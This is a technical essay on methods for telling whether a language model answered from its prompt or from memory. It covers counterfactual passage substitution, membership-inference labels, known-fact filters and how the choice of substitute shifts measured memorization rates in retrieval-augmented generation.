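# Using contradictory contexts to label whether a language model answered from its prompt or from memory

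## The question these labels answer, and why training-data membership does not answer it

When a large language model states a fact, the fact can come from its weights or from its prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted until the model predicted its training text well. Information that the model can produce from its weights without help from the prompt is its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. Information in the prompt, such as a pasted article, is contextual knowledge, or context.

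In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer, often with citations. Companies use RAG for search, customer support and medical questions because the documents can be newer than the model's training data and readers can check them. These benefits depend on the model basing its answer on the passages.

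When a model's answer matches the retrieved passage, there is usually no way to tell whether the model used the passage. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Norway, the passage says it is Oslo, and the model answers "Oslo". The model may have taken the name from the passage, but if it already knew the capital, it would have given the same answer without the passage. Statisticians would call this an identification problem, because both mechanisms predict the same observation and collecting more matching answers can't distinguish them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this situation is common because the collections that RAG systems search often overlap with the text that models were trained on.

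An experimenter can solve this by making the two sources give different answers. The experimenter first asks the model for Norway's capital with no passage, and its closed-book answer, Oslo, becomes the memory answer. The experimenter then replaces every "Oslo" in the passage with "Bergen", another Norwegian city, and asks again with the edited passage, which makes Bergen the substitute answer.

| The passage gives | The model answers | Source label |
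|---|---|---|
| Oslo | Oslo | none possible, since both sources give Oslo |
| Bergen | Bergen | context |
| Bergen | Oslo | memory |
| Bergen | neither city, or both | undetermined |

Shayne Longpre and colleagues introduced this kind of substitution for question answering in 2021. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) apply it mostly to dates and other numbers. They find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout those passages, and ask the question again. Each decided case yields a source label for one example. Researchers can use these labels to compute a memorization ratio (memory answers divided by memory answers plus substitute answers) or to train detectors. Some also look for ways to label the source without a contradiction.

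### Supporting an answer and producing it

The unedited Norway passage supports the answer "Oslo" whether the model took the answer from the passage or from memory, because if the passage is true, so is the answer. To test whether the answer came from the passage, one can check if a different passage would have changed it. According to Abbas and colleagues, a citation implies both "that the passage supports the statement, and that the passage produced it".

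The usual automatic check on citations tests only whether the cited text supports the answer. It runs a natural language inference model, which scores how far one text follows from another. Given the Oslo passage and the answer "Oslo", this model should give a high score, and the score would be correct even if the language model had answered entirely from memory.

Abbas and colleagues ran their edits on six open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They found that 1.2% of citable claims came from memory in the smallest model and 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as the answers from context. A citation is therefore almost no evidence of whether an answer came from the context or from memory.

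They also report that, on every model, inference-based checking separated memory answers from context answers no better than chance. Some of that failure is probably due to the checker and its handling of dates. The checker read the edited passages, which no longer contained the value that a memory answer gave, so a good checker should have noticed the mismatch. This makes the result slightly weaker evidence than it seems, but the Oslo example is enough to show that support for an answer doesn't establish its origin.

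### Labels from the training data

A membership label records whether a document was in the model's training data. It requires no editing of the text, and it seems to show where an answer came from. If the document was in the training data, the model might be reciting it, and if it was not, the model presumably had to read it in the prompt. Membership inference, the attempt to work out this label from the model's behaviour, already has a large literature because of its uses in privacy and copyright.

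Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have had to guess at the true labels. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, did it with dates. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, takes Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and pages created after 1 January 2023 as non-members, 394 of each. A model that finished training somewhere in between could have seen the old pages and cannot have seen the new ones. They also proposed a detector, Min-K% Prob. It takes the fifth of a text's tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability and averages their log-probabilities, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely. The detector reached an average AUROC of 0.72 on WikiMIA. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is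 guessing.)

Yu and colleagues tried to get closer to the source question by looking at the model's internal states. Their method runs the model twice, once with a 128-token Wikipedia passage and a request to continue it, and once with the request alone. At every layer, the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. They take the difference between the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, h_with and h_without. To reduce each layer's difference to a single number, they use 100 examples to find the direction v along which the differences vary most, then compute (h_with − h_without) · v, which measures how far the passage shifted the hidden state along v. A simple classifier takes roughly ten to twenty of these numbers per passage and learns to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

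On 250 passages per model, the classifier reached AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Likelihood baselines, including Min-K% Prob, reached 0.55 to 0.60. Features taken from the generated text and the output probabilities averaged only 0.58, so the signal the classifier uses is in the hidden states.

The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the likelihood baselines don't use hidden states. When Yu and colleagues gave a classifier only the document's final-layer hidden state, with no second run for comparison, it averaged 0.76 against 0.84 for the full method, and it did better than the full method on both Llama models. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.778 in the main comparison and 0.957 in a later one on the same benchmark.

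### Is it membership at all?

The date split is a more serious worry. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to sort WikiMIA's members from its non-members without using a language model. A classifier that used only the words on each page caught 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published attack with access to a model caught 43.2% at the same error rate. Old and new pages read differently, and a hidden state can reflect that difference as well as a word count can. BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, has the same problem. Yu and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 on it as a sign that their method generalises, but the word-count classifier reached 0.914.

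To control for topic, Yu and colleagues replaced the random non-members with ones that resembled the members in subject matter. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.06 on the three models they tried, which is decent evidence that crude topic differences don't explain the result. Matching by topic does little to control for dates, however, since a page on a 2016 election and a page on a 2023 election are very similar in topic.

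The non-member labels are also doubtful because Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba released all nine models in 2024, and a Wikipedia page from early 2023 could easily have ended up in their training data. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) moved the cutoff to March 2024 for newer models because the original was out of date. Yu and colleagues give an even earlier boundary for their non-members, 1 February 2018. If many of the supposed non-members were in the training data, a classifier that separates the two groups at 0.95 is probably separating them by something other than membership.

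On the MIMIR benchmark, the method fell to chance, with AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.552. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MIMIR, reports that for each kind of text, members came from the training set of the Pile, a public corpus, and non-members from its test set. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to MIMIR drawing members and non-members from different corpora, but that difference should have made the two groups easier to separate. If the 2024 description is right, MIMIR is the fairer test, because the age of a text no longer reveals whether it is a member. *LLM Dataset Inference* reports a similar drop for Min-K% Prob, from an AUROC near 0.7 on WikiMIA to near 0.5 on matched Wikipedia splits of the Pile.

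MIMIR is meant for models trained on the Pile, as *Gap-K%* (2026) notes. Its split may be meaningless for Llama, Mistral or Qwen models, whose training data could easily include both halves. In that case, the chance result is little evidence about the method, but the problem with the WikiMIA result remains.

Better attacks might not fix this. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on known data, so their membership labels were certain. They used one of the strongest attacks available, with 128 comparison models for each target, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

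### What a perfect membership label would leave open

Even flawless membership labels would not show whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory, because membership describes a whole document and the question is about one fact in one answer. A model can read "Oslo" from an encyclopedia page about Norway in its prompt even if it was trained on that page. It can also recall "Oslo" from memory when the prompt contains a news story from this morning that mentions Norway's capital. The model was not trained on that story, but it learned the fact from many other pages.

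Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a model may process a document from the prompt even when it was in the training data, and that a document outside the training data may resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall. They argue that membership makes recall more likely, and their method tests whether this difference is detectable in aggregate. The method does not establish the source of any individual generation, and failing to detect a difference does not show that a model is using its context reliably.

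The edits by Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model can know a fact and still usually answer from the passage. For 425 decided claims, they checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value with no passage. It could for 220, but after the edit it followed the altered passage on 191 of those and answered from memory on only 29 (13.2%). Among the 205 claims where it could not produce the value, 6 answers (2.9%) were labelled memory. Prior knowledge does matter, but labelling every known fact "memory" would have been wrong 87% of the time. Knowing the exact value is surely a better clue than having trained on a document that contains it.

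The non-member label is also weak because "not in the training data" depends on how one matches texts. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that it could complete verbatim from their first half. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. When the filter removed only exact copies, the new model could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences verbatim. When the filter removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new model could still complete about 1%.

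For the surviving sequences they traced back, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Under harsher filters, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Arguably, the near-duplicates were members all along and the matching rule was too narrow. But the membership labels would still mislead someone who wants source labels, because they mark text as "non-member" even though it came from the model's weights.

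They also produced the effect deliberately, by fine-tuning models on garbled copies of texts too recent for the models to have seen. They made up to 2,000 copies of each text by replacing tokens at random or flipping letters between upper and lower case. When they replaced every second token, no copy shared even a two-token run with the original, yet a model with half a billion parameters still learned to complete the original verbatim.

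Membership tests can also miss facts that a model learned in training. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data, keeping the wording or the meaning close, and existing tests confidently classified the modified texts as non-members. Rewording a sentence this way need not change the fact it states. "Norway's capital is Oslo" and "Oslo is the capital of Norway" are different strings, but a model that learned from one can answer from memory when the prompt contains the other.

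Yu and colleagues list ground-truth source labels as the first requirement for getting from their signal to actual source attribution. These are examples in which the experiment's design forces the model to use either the context or its memory, so the source is known before anyone looks at a hidden state. The list also includes interventions on the layers their method picks out and a comparison with human judgments of which source a model relied on.

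## Finding what the model already believes, and which facts the filter leaves out

Before researchers can write a context that contradicts the model's memory, they need to know what the model answers without one. A single closed-book question, like the one about Norway's capital, is rarely enough, because the model may have guessed, and sometimes the question contains the answer. Researchers therefore ask more carefully and discard the facts that fail their checks. The discarded facts differ from the ones they keep, so filtering changes how often the model appears to answer from memory.

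### Asking without a passage

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) uses facts from ParaRel, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Norway, capital and Oslo. The researchers turn the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, have the model complete it without a passage, and record the completion as the memory answer. The model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and stops after ten tokens.

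An unfinished sentence can allow more than one type of answer. "Napoleon passed away in" could end with "Longwood" or with "1821", and if the model gives a year without the passage and a place with it, the experimenter can't compare the two answers. Tighidet and colleagues therefore put a short description of the expected answer type and one solved example before each sentence, and wrote both by hand for every relation.

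Recording the model's memory answer can still go wrong. In one published example, Llama3-8B's recorded memory answer for the capital of Harney County was "Oregon", the state that contains the county. When a false statement then placed the capital in Taiwan, the model answered "Burns", the real county seat. "Burns" was not in the false statement, so it almost certainly came from memory. But it matched neither the recorded memory answer nor the substitute answer, so the researchers counted the case as undetermined and discarded it.

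The next step is to repeat the question in other words and keep the fact only if the answers agree. Tighidet and colleagues take a single greedy answer, and greedy decoding always returns something, so a model that has no information about a subject still gets a "memory answer". Asking both "Which city is the capital of Norway?" and "From which city does Norway's government rule?" is a quick way to check whether "Oslo" was a guess. Sampling several answers at random also helps, because the greedy answer doesn't show whether another answer was almost as probable.

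The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model favours the memorised answer over the one in the passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models a false statement about a country's capital, then asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0.0% of cases when the question had the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and in 95.0% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. An experimenter should therefore use the same wording with and without the passage. Otherwise a change in the answer may come from the wording rather than the passage.

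The last check removes facts whose object can be guessed from the subject's name. A model trained on almost no text about Croatia can still guess that the official language is Croatian, because the question contains most of the answer. Tighidet and colleagues compare the two names with the Jaro-Winkler measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two strings share many characters in similar positions, especially at the beginning. They drop facts that score above 0.8. This removes Norway's official language, since "Norway" and "Norwegian" score about 0.88, but keeps its capital, since "Norway" and "Oslo" score below 0.5. The check removed nearly a third of ParaRel's 5,313 subject-relation pairs, leaving about 3,600.

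The measure gives a bonus for shared beginnings, so it is weak at catching subjects whose names reveal the answer at the end. For example, the raw data includes "Internet censorship is a subclass of censorship", whose two names score only about 0.45. The check also removes facts that the model may really have learned, such as Niger's border with Nigeria.

A check that deletes many of the official-language facts probably also shifts the overall memory rate, even though the model hasn't changed, because it leaves a different mix of relations. Fouilhé and colleagues found the most reliance on memory for official languages, an average of 58% across their models, against 7% for company headquarters.

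### False beliefs work too

A memory answer doesn't have to be true. Suppose a model's closed-book answer for the capital of Australia is "Sydney". If the passage gives Canberra and the model still answers "Sydney", the answer came from memory, as "Oslo" did in the Norway case. Tighidet and colleagues keep false beliefs, and would accept even "Paris is the capital of Italy", because they are interested in what the model learned, not whether it is correct. False beliefs are also convenient because a true passage can contradict them, so nobody has to invent a falsehood.

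Some studies do need the model's beliefs to be true. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models warn a user whose document contains an error. A model can give that warning only if it has the right answer, so they kept only questions that every model in the study answered correctly.

It is less clear whether models hold on to true and false beliefs equally firmly. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested a version of ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its memorization ratio was 51% when its closed-book answer was wrong and 18% when that answer was right. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves.

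The two groups in that comparison differed in more than whether the belief was true. True beliefs were paired with false passages written by ChatGPT, and false beliefs with passages containing the correct answer. ChatGPT's long answers may be another problem. Only 26% of its closed-book answers matched the reference exactly, though on average they contained 60% of the reference's words. If exact matching decided which beliefs counted as wrong, many of those beliefs were correct answers inside long sentences. Of the seven open-weight models that answered the same questions, only LLaMA2 13B showed a clear difference in the same direction, 18% against 8%. The other six showed little difference or a difference in the opposite direction.

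A newer result suggests the opposite. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) reminded models of their earlier answer and then contradicted it. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the new value for 83% of its wrong answers and 57% of its correct ones, while the other four models showed no significant difference. There is no good reason here to discard false beliefs, but it makes sense to record which beliefs are true and report results for true and false beliefs separately.

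### Strict rules and lenient rules

The remaining choice is how much agreement to require. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule in its benchmark, TriState-Bench, which holds 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, each with three differently worded questions. The model answers each question greedily, then several more times with random sampling. A question counts as matched only if the greedy answer and enough of the samples are correct, and as missed only if the greedy answer is wrong and few samples are correct. A fact is known if the model matches all three questions and unknown if it misses all three. The paper excludes all other facts.

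A lenient rule, such as the single greedy answer that Tighidet and colleagues and Jin and colleagues use, counts guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model never learned where a small company has its headquarters and guesses London. It is then shown a passage that gives Lyon, and it answers "Lyon". The label "context" is correct, but the experimenter would be wrong to report that the model gave up its knowledge in favour of the passage, because it had none. Lenient rules therefore make models look more likely to abandon what they know than they are.

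A strict rule makes the opposite mistake and throws out facts the model knows. If the model answers each of three wordings correctly with probability p, and the wordings are independent, it passes all three with probability p³. A fact with p = 0.9 would survive 73% of the time, and one with p = 0.7 only 34% of the time. A guess with p = 0.2, which the rule is meant to remove, would survive less than 1% of the time. Real paraphrases are correlated, so the true losses are smaller, but the facts the model knows best are still the most likely to survive.

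For the label itself, I'd call the lenient error (if it deserves the name) the cheaper one.

If the model guesses London without a passage, then answers "London" again when the passage says Lyon, the answer still came from its weights. A strict rule is worth the facts it leaves out when the claim is about knowledge, such as the claim that a passage can override a fact the model knows well.

To supply source labels for false beliefs, TriState-Bench should require a model's answers to its three questions to agree with each other, even if they are wrong. Its current rule compares each answer with the truth, so it puts a model that gives three different wrong answers in the same "unknown" group as a model that gives the same wrong answer three times. Only the second model has a memory answer that a passage could contradict.

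### Each model needs its own list

A list of the facts one model can recall is wrong for another model. When Jiang and colleagues tested four models on the same facts, the share that a model consistently got wrong ranged from 11.1% to 20.3%. The models did unusually well on place names and unusually badly on scientific terms.

Old benchmarks have the same problem in a worse form. ConflictQA, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, contains memory answers from models of that period, such as an early GPT-4. A later model may have learned different answers. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football world champions, who were Argentina until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Suppose a benchmark from 2024 stores "Argentina" as the memory answer and happens to use "Spain" as the substitute in its passage. A model whose training data includes the 2026 final would answer "Spain"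 with or without the passage. The passage doesn't conflict with the model's memory, but the old answer key would still label the answer "context".

If the substitute were "Brazil", the new model's answer, "Spain", would match neither value and count as undetermined. So stale memory answers cause some answers from memory to be labeled as context answers and others as undetermined. Asking every model again, closed-book, before using the benchmark fixes both problems. Luo and colleagues did this with ConflictQA and kept only the items that all their models repeatedly answered correctly.

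They applied a similar rule to their own questions, which cover health, economics and psychology. They kept a question only if each of the five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of the 142 usable questions. Using the same questions for all five models makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out facts that only some of the models recall reliably. A separate list for each model keeps more facts, but the models are then tested on somewhat different questions, so results on the shared facts are worth reporting as well.

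### What a known-facts filter does to the rate

The Qwen2.5-7B results from Abbas and colleagues show how much a filter changes the memory rate, because the edits covered known and unknown values alike:

| Could the model give the original value with no passage? | Decided claims | Answers from memory | Memory rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 | 13.2% |
| No | 205 | 6 | 2.9% |
| All claims | 425 | 35 | 8.2% |

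Keeping only known facts would have given a rate of 13.2%. Without the filter, the rate is 8.2%, the average of the two groups weighted by size (0.518 × 13.2% + 0.482 × 2.9%). The filtered rate is 1.6 times as high, even though the model and its behaviour are the same.

Both figures are valid. The first estimates how often the model answers from memory when its memory holds the value, and the second estimates how many of the claims in this collection came from memory. Someone who wants to know how many citations in a RAG system are misleading needs the second, because the first, 13.2%, would overstate the problem by more than half.

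The unfiltered rate is also misleading for comparing models, because it mixes how many facts a model has memorized with how often it answers from memory rather than the passage when it could do either. A filter separates the two. Fouilhé and colleagues found near-zero memory rates for small models on questions about who wrote a book. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got 0% of these questions right closed-book, so they had no memorized answer to give, and their low rates aren't evidence that they favor the passage. Abbas and colleagues report that memory answers increase with model size, which may be partly because larger models have memorized more facts.

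Even the protocol without a closed-book filter leaves out some facts. It needs a number that appears both in the model's first answer and in the passages. It found one in roughly 70% of answers to ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, but in only 16.5% and 21.8% of answers on the two other question sets. It also misses false beliefs. Suppose the passages give 1977 and the model remembers 1978. The model first answers 1977, from the passages. After the edit, an answer from memory would be 1978, which matches neither the original value nor the substitute, so the protocol would discard it. Abbas and colleagues discarded between 19% and 24% of their records because the answer gave neither value, and nobody knows how many of those were false beliefs.

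### Six memory answers that the model supposedly didn't know

The 2.9% in the table is odd because it represents six cases in which Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the value without a passage, but gave that value when the passages contradicted it. Abbas and colleagues don't explain these cases.

The closed-book question may have missed some facts the model had memorized. A question is short, while a passage about the same subject contains names and events that could help the model recall a date, even after someone has changed the date itself. The model answered from memory on 13.2% of the claims it was known to have memorized. If the rate was the same for the missed claims, the six memory answers in the "no" group would imply roughly 45 missed claims, or around a fifth of the group's 205. The true number could be higher, since facts that are hard to recall are probably easier to override.

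It could also be much lower, because some of the six may be errors. Abbas and colleagues found that one of their 35 memory labels came from matching "1982" inside "1982-83", though they don't say whether it was one of these six. The edited passages may also have contained clues. If a passage still gives someone's birth year and their age at an event, a model can work out the year of the event, and its answer would be labeled "memory" even though it came from the context.

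Six cases are too few to settle this. A better test would ask the model several paraphrases of the closed-book question for each of the 205 claims and sample several answers to each paraphrase. If the original value appeared for the six claims but rarely for the others, the model probably knew those six values and the original closed-book question missed this.

A forced choice can also detect weak knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the correct answer and to a random wrong one, with no false statement in the prompt. Small models that never produced the correct author still gave the correct answer the higher probability at least half the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so only a score well above half is evidence of knowledge.

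### Do models hold on to well-known facts more firmly?

If models answer from memory more often when a fact is well known, a filter that favours well-known facts will inflate the memory rate further. The older evidence mostly suggests that they do. Jin and colleagues used PopQA, a question set that scores each subject's popularity, and found that models relied on the passages for obscure subjects and shifted towards memory as the subjects became more popular. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each subject occurs in the Pile. In all four of their models, the subjects of memory answers were more frequent than the subjects of context answers. One of the four, Pythia-1.4B, was trained on the Pile, so its counts come from its actual training data.

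Fouilhé and colleagues got a more mixed result with 218 countries and a general word-frequency list. Models relied more on memory for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. The researchers suggest that models trained on enough text may store even rare facts well, or that the word list is a poor guide to the training data. Another possible explanation is that these two models answered from memory too rarely for frequency to make a visible difference. In a test of different wordings from the same study, they gave the memorised capital in response to the standard question only 0.0% and 2.1% of the time.

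The same problem affects Jeripity Venkata's finding that a subject's popularity made little difference to how often most models followed a contradictory context. The study split 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and contradicted each fact with one sentence. Four of the five models followed that sentence in 97% to 100% of cases for the least-viewed subjects and 94% to 99% for the most-viewed. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 95% to 72%.

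Popularity mattered more when the model's own closed-book answer appeared in the conversation before the contradiction. Four of the five models then followed the contradiction much less often for the most-viewed subjects, with a gap of 21 to 31 percentage points. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still followed it about 95% of the time in every group. So popularity can matter a good deal, but models follow a single contradicting sentence so often that its effect is hard to see.

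Page views measure how popular a subject is, not whether the model knows the fact, so "certainty" is too strong a name for what separates Jeripity Venkata's page-view groups. Closed-book accuracy was between 40% and 62%, and the models were probably wrong more often on obscure subjects. Some of the gap may therefore be the difference between answers the models knew and answers they guessed. The paper lists closed-book correctness among the factors it did not control for.

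Abbas and colleagues measured confidence more directly, as the probability that the model gives to the original value when the prompt contains no passage. Ranking claims by this probability separated memory answers from context answers with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 across their six models. Their test used ordinary retrieved passages and no reminder of an earlier answer, so confidence seems to matter in the usual setting, and popularity is a rough stand-in for it.

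Even when a model is confident of a fact, it often won't answer from memory if a passage contradicts it. With greedy decoding, the four models given false passages about facts that had passed TriState-Bench's strict test gave exactly the correct answer only 1% to 5% of the time. Exact matching somewhat understates their accuracy, since three of them scored only 72% to 92% on the same facts with no passage, but the drop is still very large. A strict filter therefore doesn't guarantee many memory answers, and how far it raises their rate depends on the model and the passages.

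### Correcting for the filter

The simplest remedy is to report how many facts each step removed. A phrase such as "13.2% of known claims, which were 52% of all claims" gives readers most of what they need. These counts also show when a result is based on a small and unusual subset, such as the 86 of 142 questions that Luo and colleagues kept.

Sorting facts into confidence bands is even better than splitting them into known and unknown, because it doesn't require defending a particular threshold. An experimenter can ask each closed-book question twenty times, record how often the most common answer comes up, and sort the facts into bands by that frequency. Comparing the memory rate across bands then shows whether confidence matters for that model. Page views shouldn't replace this step, for the reasons above.

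One can estimate the memory rate for a different mix of facts by weighting each band's rate by the band's share of that mix. For the two Qwen2.5-7B bands, if the model had learned 80% of the facts that users ask about, the expected memory rate would be 0.8 × 13.2% + 0.2 × 2.9%, or about 11.1%. If it had learned only 20% of them, which is plausible for a company's internal documents, the rate would be about 5.0%. These estimates assume that each band's rate stays the same in the new setting.

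The calculation needs the 2.9% rate for unknown facts, which an experimenter can't measure if the filter has already deleted those facts. Treating the missing rate as zero would give 6.8% for the original collection, instead of the measured 8.2%. Anyone who plans to reweight should therefore run the edits on at least a sample of the facts that fail the filter.

That sample has to be fairly large. With six memory answers out of 205, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 6.2%, by the same interval method that Abbas and colleagues use for their overall rates. In the example where the model has learned only 20% of the facts, this uncertainty alone gives estimates ranging from 3.7% to 7.6%.

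## Writing a passage that contradicts the model

Once the experimenter has a reliable memory answer, such as "Oslo" for Norway's capital, they write a passage that gives a different answer. The choice of substitute can more than triple the share of answers labelled "memory", and a careless edit can double it, though researchers often treat the task as simple find-and-replace. Readers therefore need to know how the experimenter made the passages to interpret a memory rate.

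### Four rules for replacing an answer

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure that later researchers have widely copied. They start with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. They use a named entity recognizer, which finds names and numbers in text and sorts them by type, to select questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location. A script then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. They compare four rules for choosing the replacement and illustrate them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", which the passage answers with Saint Peter.

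| Rule | Saint Peter becomes | What the rule tests | Fluent, according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Simon Peter, another name for him | whether a harmless rewording upsets the model | 86% |
| Corpus | Mary Quant, a person from another answer in the dataset | memory against a substitute of the same type | 84% |
| Type swap | the United Nations | whether the model resists nonsense | 16% |
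| Popularity | John Wayne, a person with a chosen level of Wikipedia page views | whether a famous substitute is more convincing | 98% |

Replacing Oslo with Bergen is an example of the corpus rule, the one that yields ordinary source labels. The alias rule creates no conflict, since Simon Peter is also a correct answer, so it works as a control. Longpre and colleagues tried the alias rule on T5, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. T5 had answered all of these questions correctly from the unedited passages, but after the edit at least 15% of its answers matched neither name. Strict string matching explains part of this, but some undetermined answers in a conflict experiment are probably due to the editing rather than the conflict.

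The raters also tried to answer each question from its passage. They picked the expected answer for 91% of the original passages and 82% of those edited under the corpus rule, so the edit seems to have made the answer unclear in roughly one passage in ten. If a model answers from memory after reading such a passage, that isn't clear evidence that it disregarded the passage's answer.

Replacing an answer with one of a different type raised the memorization ratio. When a name replaced a date or a number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. It gave the substitute more often when the original answer was a name. For questions whose answers did not appear in the fine-tuning data, the ratio stayed low whatever the swap. A substitute of the wrong type therefore seems to make a model answer from memory only if it has memorized the original answer strongly.

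If a passage puts the United Nations in charge of the gates of heaven and the model answers "Saint Peter", the label "memory" is correct. But a high memory rate on such passages partly reflects how implausible they are. The substitute's popularity has a similar but milder effect. T5 gave the substitute more often when it was a famous person, at least for questions whose answers appeared in the fine-tuning data.

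### A substitute that memory cannot supply

The label "context" is reliable only if the model would not have produced the substitute without the passage. Bergen is therefore a slightly risky choice, since a model with little information about Norway might name it anyway. To guard against this, Tighidet and colleagues collect all the objects that occur with the same relation and rank them by the probability the model assigns them without a passage. They keep the three least probable, which yields about 10,000 false statements. If the model then repeats one of these objects, it almost certainly got it from the prompt.

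Substitutes drawn from the same relation can still be implausible, and some are nearly as absurd as a type swap. Tighidet and colleagues' published examples include "Harare is the capital city of Florida", a Kingdom of Hungary with its capital in Connecticut, and OneDrive owned by Toyota. Pythia-1.4B answered "Zimbabwe" to the first, while Mistral-7B followed the context in the second. All four models followed the context more often than their memory, so implausible substitutes don't guarantee memory answers. But the study didn't test plausible substitutes for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the memory answers the implausibility caused.

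The labels were meant for training a classifier, and the need for clean labels may justify some absurd passages. But substituting the least probable object is a poor choice for measuring how often a RAG system ignores its documents. It is also stricter than necessary, since a substitute only has to be improbable, and the least probable object is rarely the most sensible one. If the model would say "Bergen" from memory 1% of the time, only about 1% of cases would be falsely labeled "context".

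With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read this probability and choose the most plausible candidate with a probability below 1%. With a closed model, the experimenter has to estimate it by sampling many answers. If none of 20 closed-book answers is "Bergen", that rules out only rates above about 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 such answers.

Plausible substitutes don't always lower the memory rate. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, noticed that random substitutes of the same broad type could be silly, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" for a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. They tried answers that fit another reading of the same question, expecting the model to accept these more readily. Instead, the model gave the original answer in 5.8% of cases, compared with 2.4% for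 random substitutes on the same question set. With answers that were correct at another date, the rate was 14.5%, compared with 4.7% for random substitutes, but the 14.5% represents only 8 of 55 questions.

Chen and colleagues attribute the surprising result mainly to questions whose answers the model had already seen in fine-tuning. That seems reasonable but doesn't fully explain why two kinds of substitute differ on the same question set. Both rates are low, and the filtering left somewhat different questions in each comparison, so the difference is weak evidence against using plausible substitutes.

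### One line, an edited document or a new passage

The shortest contradiction is a statement such as "The capital of Norway is Bergen", the form that Tighidet and colleagues use. It is easy to control because no other text contradicts it. An edited document is closer to what a search program returns, but the rest of it still describes the original answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of automatic substitutions, lists two typical faults of its script, which leaves abbreviations and pronouns unchanged and can put a foreign city into a phrase such as "born in [City], Illinois".

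In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues, who created the ConflictQA benchmark, replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States. The new sentence read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The monument and the country both still point to the original city. Xie and colleagues think leftover details like these explain why earlier models seemed to stick stubbornly to their memory.

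Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write new passages. They gave it a false answer of the same type as the memory answer, and it made up evidence for that false answer. A natural language inference model then checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers reviewed 200 examples by hand and found that this checker was right on 99% of them. Models that had mostly kept giving their memory answers with the edited text now mostly gave the false answer. When the prompt contained two of the new passages and no other evidence, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8% across eight models.

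Xie and colleagues attribute models' readier acceptance of the new passages to coherence, but these passages also differ from the edited ones in other ways. One claims that the town of Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the government's official website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. A passage like this gives several arguments and cites an official source, while the edited sentence about London does neither. The experiment shows that models accept a well-argued falsehood more readily than a clumsy one, but not which of the improvements mattered.

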